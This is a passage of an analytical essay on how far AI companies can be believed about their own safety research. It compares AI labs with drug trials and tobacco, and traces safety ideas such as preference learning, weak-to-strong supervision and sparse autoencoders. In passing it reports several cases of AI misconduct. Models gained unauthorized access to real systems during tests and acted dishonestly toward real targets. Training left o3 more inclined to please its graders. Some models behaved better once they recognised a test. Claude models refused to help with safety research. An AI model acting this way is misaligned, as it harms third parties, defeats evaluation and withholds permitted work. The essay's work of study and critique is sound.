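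This may reflect which papers companies now release. The share of papers with industry authors has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining papers may be essentially academic research, with little commercial value to protect. A company could share everything behind the papers it sends to conferences and still keep its most important findings to itself. A paper also counts as having industry authors if a single company employee wrote it with a team of professors.

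None of the seven items covers whether outsiders can get the model, which matters most for many safety results. A paper about a secret model could score high by linking to its code, using public test questions and describing its hardware. The study also covered only conference papers, so it doesn't measure how well labs document the research they publish as web posts and system cards. Even a link to code doesn't guarantee that the code will run. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for only 48 percent.

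### Attempts to make up for missing access

Anthropic has sometimes invited outside researchers to comment on an article before publication and printed their comments at the end. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies how a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, includes several such comments, some from researchers who had replicated parts of the work. This is more informative than ordinary peer review because readers can see the comments and because referees seldom replicate anything. But Anthropic chose the commenters, and an editor seeking a harder test might have chosen others. The article also used networks small enough for outside researchers to train. Commenters on an experiment inside Claude would have to rely much more on Anthropic's own figures.

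Joint authorship gives outsiders a closer look at a lab's research. Apollo's researchers designed the reward-seeking study with OpenAI and wrote most of the paper, and their reputation doesn't depend on o3's sales. OpenAI published the finding even though it reflected poorly on the company's training methods. That is good evidence that OpenAI will release some unwelcome results, although this one concerned old checkpoints it had never sold.

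Apollo still depended on OpenAI. An OpenAI employee carried out most of the training, and nobody can continue the work on o3 without the company's permission. An outside group that wants to be invited back also has some reason to be tactful. A joint paper is therefore not a replication, but a separate group with its own access to the checkpoints could provide one, much as METR, an independent evaluator, has examined internal evidence at Anthropic.

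Apollo and OpenAI helped others repeat the work by publishing the invented documents, so anyone can train a downloadable model on them and measure the gap. Redwood's cheating models were a partly independent test, since the researchers had not trained them. Much of this was possible because OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. PARC similarly gave laser printers to universities, although the printers were the invention itself, while gpt-oss-120b is a substitute for the model in question.

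The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of research on AI risks, written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its reference list has an asterisk next to any source that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half its authors at such companies, including the system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reviewed a draft of the report, but the writers decided what to change.

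The marking is incomplete. "Attention Is All You Need" has no asterisk, although its authors worked at Google, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback has none either. Both appeared at an academic conference, so the compilers may have treated the conference as the publisher, but the rule about authors should still have applied to both papers. Joint work is harder to classify. The reward-seeking paper has only two OpenAI authors out of eight, so it would probably not get an asterisk, while the version on OpenAI's blog would.

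An asterisk also shows only who produced a source. Other groups may have reproduced a company's finding many times, while nobody may have checked a university's paper. A second symbol for results that an independent team has reproduced would be more useful to a government official deciding how much to rely on a claim. Assigning it would take far more work, and very few system cards would qualify.

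## Can a company be believed about the safety of its own product?

Shannon's theorem applied to every communication channel, and AT&T's telephone sales did not depend on whether it was true. A system card, by contrast, describes a product that its publisher wants to sell. If the tests go badly, the company may have to delay the model, pay for more safeguards or explain itself to regulators, so it has a conflict of interest. The older laboratories seldom faced one so direct. IBM came close in 1976, when the designer of its cipher assured a workshop that the company had not put a trap door in it.

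### The drug and tobacco comparison

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that technology companies use grants to universities much as tobacco companies did. In 1954, after early evidence that smoking caused cancer, American cigarette makers promised to pay for independent research and set up a committee that funded university scientists for decades. The grants improved the industry's image and let it favour research questions that drew attention away from cigarettes. Abdalla and Abdalla found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies.

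That count shows how common the funding is, but not whether it changed anyone's findings. It also concerns professors, while a lab's own employees write its system cards and depend on the company for their whole salary. The comparison with tobacco is too harsh in another respect, because the leaders of AI labs often warn in public that their technology could be dangerous. The chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but the industry publicly denied it for another thirty years.

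Drug research is a closer match, since most medicines are useful and most of the scientists who test them are honest. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of company money in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They combined studies comparing trials sponsored by the manufacturer with trials funded by others. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The review's estimate for reported side effects was too uncertain to show a difference.

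The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to groups, and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. A referee who looked only at those methods would miss the bias. It can enter earlier, when a company chooses a weak rival treatment for comparison, or later, when it decides which results to publish. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

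AI labs make similar choices about which dangers to test for and which results to put in a system card. But nobody has made the same measurement for AI safety research, so readers can't use the figure of 1.27 to decide how much to discount a system card.

### Bad news from the company itself

Defenders reply that the labs publish damaging findings about their own models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It was able to contact two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI also put its name to the study that found training had made its o3 model more inclined to please its graders.

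An admission of this kind deserves more belief than a reassurance from the same company. Suppose an independent tester passes 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of unsafe ones, while a company that designs its own test passes 95 percent and 60 percent. These numbers are made up, but they show how bias affects good and bad news differently:

| Result | Effect on the odds that the model is safe |
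|---|---|
| Independent tester passes it | Multiplied by 3 |
| Company passes it | Multiplied by about 1.6 |
| Independent tester fails it | Divided by 7 |
| Company fails it | Divided by 8 |

A reader should therefore discount the company's good news but believe its bad news. But publishing some bad news doesn't make the rest of its claims reliable. The organizations in Anthropic's case might have discovered the intrusions later, and a company that discloses first can choose the wording. A company could also admit to several embarrassing incidents and leave out the one test result that would have stopped a release.

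The labs' defenders also point out that nobody else has the access to do the research. This is true of training records and unreleased models, but only because the companies control them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but found that two Claude models, one of which Anthropic had not yet released, often refused to help with safety research.

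Companies can also refuse outside testing. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Three months later a British minister wrote in a parliamentary answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true if AISI tests many models but not all of them.

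### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A dispute over how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research shows what an outsider with access can add. Anthropic said in its *Risk Report* (2026), issued that August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The independent evaluator METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

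METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

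Anthropic's public sentence was literally true on its central estimate of 1.97, which is less than two, but readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the figure was to two. Drug research has the same problem. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored trials than in other trials.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the larger project behind METR's own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

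Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. It had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, then on that guess Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

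Readers can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is believable, because a rival could save months by learning which methods had worked, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR much as it would otherwise have trusted Anthropic.

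METR has given people some grounds for that trust. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. In May, METR (2026) also wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later, so the criticism had not ended the relationship. METR still warned that it might lose access to companies in future if it objected to redactions.

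METR's access was also limited. It did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, and the company could turn down individual requests. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders have no other way to measure that division.

METR published two other documents on Anthropic that autumn under different terms. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions.

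| METR's publication | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Company scores and answers, one interview, ten working days with the model | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

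Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. It cut the most from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more. An evaluator with little access may learn nothing that the company would want to redact, so an unredacted report is weak evidence that a company is being open.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the missing material. White refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's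 stated reason for secrecy is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a committee in confidence.

It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Its shares were about to go on sale, and news that AI was doubling the pace of its research might have pleased investors but alarmed regulators. Drug companies' bias is easier to predict, because they nearly always want to find that the drug works.

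### Two accounts of one incident

In July 2026, while AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks, the model took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed this in August in its *Incident Report* and later said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model acted this way.

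Anthropic could have blamed the incident on a badly run test, and AISI could have blamed it on a badly behaved model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out in August that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some of its safeguards. AISI was therefore also investigating a problem in which it had a part. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and several similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

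At first AISI wasn't sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI replayed the situation to test this, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A misunderstanding therefore does not explain the behaviour well.

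In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic also criticized its model's conduct, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic would have found it hard to publish a much milder assessment while AISI held the same records and was writing its own account. Their agreement is good evidence that the model behaved badly, but neither analysis replicates the other, because both concern the same incident.

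AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. The models may have behaved better because they had become safer or because they had recognized the test. A company reporting on itself might have been tempted to mention only the first explanation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's staff can see more than any visiting evaluator, but the company can fire them. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

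The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had explained their dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly about safety. Korbak said the company had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the software company Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

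OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say publicly which information the researchers had mishandled or who had received it.

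The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by sharing something that matters for safety. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rule said and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke it. None of this was public. Outsiders also could not see the records behind Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru.

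The dismissals may affect other employees whichever side is right. Staff who don't know what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying very little. OpenAI also has a real interest in confidentiality, and a lab that can't rely on its staff to protect secrets will probably let fewer outsiders in.

### What makes a company's word more credible

The best evidence for outside access comes from drug regulation. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) examined 74 antidepressant trials that manufacturers had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had its own record of each result.

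| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as favourable | Published as unfavourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfavourable or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) favourable. According to the FDA's files, the true share was 51 percent. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because companies had to register them in advance and submit even disappointing results.

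No one has a comparable list for AI models. METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, and AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit. An evaluator would learn much more if a lab had to list its safety tests before running them and then account for each one. The lab would not have to publish commercial secrets. The FDA, for example, keeps some of what it receives confidential.

The right to publish matters because an evaluator that can't report a bad result adds little except its reputation. METR could not publish Anthropic's evidence, but it had negotiated the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so the parliamentary committee knew what to ask for. The evidence for this arrangement is thinner than for the drug register. It comes from one evaluator's dealings with one company, and nobody knows what less independent evaluators have agreed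 to leave out.

Evaluators also need some independence from the companies. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it access to, and free use of, their models. The labs also hire from the small group of people qualified to check them. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee objected that Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds AI research. Disclosing such ties, as METR did, lets readers take them into account, but public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies.

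The evidence for protecting staff who speak out is a handful of cases. Employees at Bell Labs alerted Lydia Sohn to Schön's matching graphs, and a paralegal copied the documents that exposed Brown & Williamson. These cases show that insiders can reveal what outsiders would miss, but not how often honest employees stay silent or how many accusations are wrong.

Written permission would help both employees and companies. Anthropic reported that when it invited METR to investigate the intrusions it had disclosed in July, it signed an agreement that allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. With such an agreement, employees know before a conversation what they may say. In a dispute, an outside arbitrator can compare what an employee said with the agreement, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for Korbak.

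## Do safety ideas outlive the teams that produced them?

OpenAI had reorganized its safety staff several times before it dismissed three of its researchers in October 2026. People who leave a lab lose access to its models, but others may keep developing the ideas they published, as happened with the Transformer after Google closed Brain. The five safety ideas traced here date from 2016 to 2023, long enough ago to see what became of each.

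### A list of problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané wrote it at Google Brain with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. They wanted to turn general worries about AI into problems that researchers could run experiments on, and illustrated five such problems with an imaginary cleaning robot.

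| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, if its reward depends on seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone with the rubbish, because people can check only a few of its decisions |
| Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
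| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, who were never a permanent team and soon dispersed. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Schulman stayed at OpenAI until 2024. METR later grew out of a research centre that Christiano started, and Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI models.

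Researchers at all the main labs still use the paper's vocabulary. In 2017, DeepMind turned several of the problems into small test games. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues drew on the paper to divide safety research into categories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reward hacking first among behaviours that become more dangerous as models improve.

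Terms are easy to adopt, so their continued use is a weak kind of survival. People still talk about reward hacking largely because nobody has solved it. Some of the terms were also older than the paper, so it is hard to say how much the paper contributed.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system when nobody can write down a good formula for success. One of their tasks was to make a simulated robot do a backflip. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a score, *r*, and estimated the chance that the person would prefer clip A to clip B as

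*P* = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person will choose A is 73 percent. When the person chooses B, training lowers A's score relative to B's. The robot practised to raise its score, the person judged new clips, and the cycle repeated. It learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

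In 2022 OpenAI reported using the same approach to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google and Meta built their own versions from published work. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a normal step in making a chatbot.

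By mid-2024 Christiano, Amodei and Leike had all left OpenAI, but companies kept using reinforcement learning from human feedback. They kept it because it made chatbots more helpful and, as Delaney and colleagues add, less likely to offend users, which protects a company's reputation.

It also has a weakness that its inventors noticed at once. One simulated robot learned to put its hand between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. People can reward only what they can see and judge, and judging gets harder as models take on more difficult tasks.

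In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed two ways to supervise models too capable for people to evaluate. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of a model, and a new model learns to imitate the whole group. By 2024, companies had adopted the safety research that improved their products, but Delaney and colleagues considered both of these methods too undeveloped to help with the models companies were selling.

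### Superalignment and its experiment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team's goal was to learn within four years how to control AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the announcement.

No such AI existed to experiment on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published that December, the team therefore used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the advanced AI. The researchers trained a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled new questions, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on its labels. They trained another copy of GPT-4 on the correct answers to find out how well it could have done. Their measure was

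share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of questions right, and GPT-4 gets 75 percent after training on the small model's labels and 90 percent after training on correct answers. With the small model's labels, GPT-4 has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90 percent. If it had just copied the small model's mistakes, it would have recovered none.

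On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weaker model that labeled its training data and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to let it keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the weaker model's labels. But it recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like the real problem of supervising AI more capable than people.

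The team acknowledged that the experiment might be too easy in two ways. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing on the same kinds of question, so the experiment may only have drawn out knowledge it already had. A very capable model might also imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team ten months into its planned four years. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. His count includes people outside the Superalignment team, and he was a critic of the company.

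Research on weak-to-strong generalization continued outside OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic and listed it among his new team's subjects. OpenAI had released code for the experiment and offered $10 million in grants for related research. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found the basic effect in models that anyone can download. Moses Charikar and colleagues at Stanford developed a theory in which the student's gain over its supervisor depends on how much the two disagree. No company has said that it relies on the method to control a product.

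### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

The break-up of Superalignment was the first of several. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to being the drummer in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing them. Its timeline and later reports give this history:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI sets up Superalignment |
| Late 2023 | It sets up the Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks |
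| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves Superalignment |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage leaves, and OpenAI dissolves his AGI Readiness team |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team and makes its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist |
| July 2026 | Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, leave, and OpenAI puts safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese |
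| End of July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbands the Preparedness team, which it denies |

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) notes that the July merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

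People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, and a company can close a team without ending its work. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. But OpenAI had allowed four years for Superalignment, and hardly anyone there led the same safety work for that long.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI rules, the framework limits what the company may develop or release based on the risk, and assigns the work to the Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group.

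A revision in April 2025 defined two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High level before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

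The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI disputed the story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and quoted a company spokesperson's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

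In both accounts, a different senior person is responsible for each danger, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mostly on whether people in that arrangement still make up a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. That would matter if, for example, a model's hacking ability helped it escape the controls on its biological knowledge.

OpenAI continued to apply the framework. On 7 August it decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, making Astra the first model to get that rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

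OpenAI is unlikely to have given a product the framework's worst rating if it had abandoned the framework. However, this account comes from OpenAI itself, which was already under pressure because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems weeks earlier. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

Outsiders can read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they can't apply it to a model they don't have. OpenAI is now under some legal pressure to keep the framework. In May 2026 it published a separate governance framework (OpenAI, 2026) that applies parts of the older one to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework also covered practices that no law required. It could drop those practices without breaking the law.

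### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, many of which are the outputs of units called neurons. Researchers found that some neurons responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron.

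If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that turns the model's activity, *x*, into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list. Its training minimizes

(error in rebuilding *x*)² + λ × (total strength of the active features).

The second term penalizes the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, cats' faces and car fronts would then each get their own feature.

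Anthropic's interpretability team demonstrated sparse autoencoders on a tiny language model in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. One feature in Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened that feature, Claude brought up the bridge constantly. OpenAI and DeepMind also trained sparse autoencoders, and DeepMind released a large collection of them publicly.

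Readable features are useful for safety only if they do some job better than a simpler tool. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether features from sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The features did worse than linear probes, which add up a model's internal numbers using weights learned from labelled examples and need much less compute. As a result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

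In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a peer-reviewed paper, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise matched the autoencoders' results on several tasks using simpler methods, though they did not rule out that autoencoders were useful for other tasks. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

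Other researchers began to doubt that they needed the method at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. Their co-authors included Steinhardt, who had helped write the 2016 list of problems. That October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers, including himself, had misread the original evidence for superposition. He blamed the confusing neurons on flaws in an old image model's design. After making ordinary improvements to it, he found that at least 99 percent of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

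In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. In a companion post, they identified neurons that detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

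Neurons may not be as easy to study as this suggests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes them as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any one word. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai, pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that the paper's sparsity figures all came from one model, and tested 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fragment fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold, so someone explaining a single prediction would have to examine more neurons in a bigger model.

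Anthropic has not given up sparse autoencoders either. In June 2026 it published a note from the same programme that called them a valuable tool and presented a new version. In January 2026 Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore such features, announced additions including Gemma Scope 2, a second DeepMind collection. DeepMind's researchers still supplied the tool to others, although they had lowered their expectations of it.

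### What kept each idea in use

| Idea | The people behind it | Use in late 2026 | What keeps it in use | What has gone, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems | Dispersed after one paper | Shared vocabulary | The problems still occur | Nothing obvious |
| Human preferences | Leading authors left OpenAI | Chatbots across the industry | It makes products better | Nothing obvious |
| Weak-to-strong experiment | OpenAI dissolved the team | Research | Public code, and a leader who moved to a rival | The four-year plan, in a reorganization |
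| Preparedness Framework | Split by subject, and OpenAI denies disbanding the team | OpenAI's own models | Company policy and, in part, the law | Possibly a single team's view of all risks, in a reorganization |
| Sparse autoencoders | Teams at Anthropic and DeepMind carried on | Research | Free tools and models | Priority at DeepMind, on evidence |

Sparse autoencoders are the only idea here that lost support mainly because of test results, and the teams that used them continued. By contrast, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team five months after it published its experiment, although no result had shown the experiment to be worthless. OpenAI dropped a plan and a promise of computing power, neither of which anyone else could supply.

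DeepMind's reputation may have sped up the retreat from sparse autoencoders. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga thought the turning point was a post by the DeepMind team, which the team itself considered a poor fit for a paper. A laboratory's reputation can therefore lead researchers to abandon an idea as well as adopt one. In this case, other groups' tests supported the decision.

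Competition can end a commitment even when no team has closed and no experiment has failed. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. Experiments on a model could not settle that argument, because it depends on how rivals behave.

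Five cases are too few to show how often any of this happens. All five are also well known, and well-known ideas are more likely to have survived. The table could not include an idea that disappeared with its team before anyone outside had heard of it.

### Does outside use keep an idea alive?

Codd's and Conway's ideas lasted because people outside IBM and PARC could build databases and design chips without help. The same explanation fits learning from human preferences very well. Rivals could rebuild the method from papers, so its survival no longer depended on its inventors staying at OpenAI. The explanation also fits the weak-to-strong experiment, which a university can repeat with small models.

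Good ideas attract outside users, so outside use may be a sign that an idea is good rather than the reason it lasts. Superalignment is a slightly better test, because the original team ended for reasons other than the quality of the idea. Work on the idea continued, but there might have been much less of it if Leike had not taken the subject to another well-funded lab.

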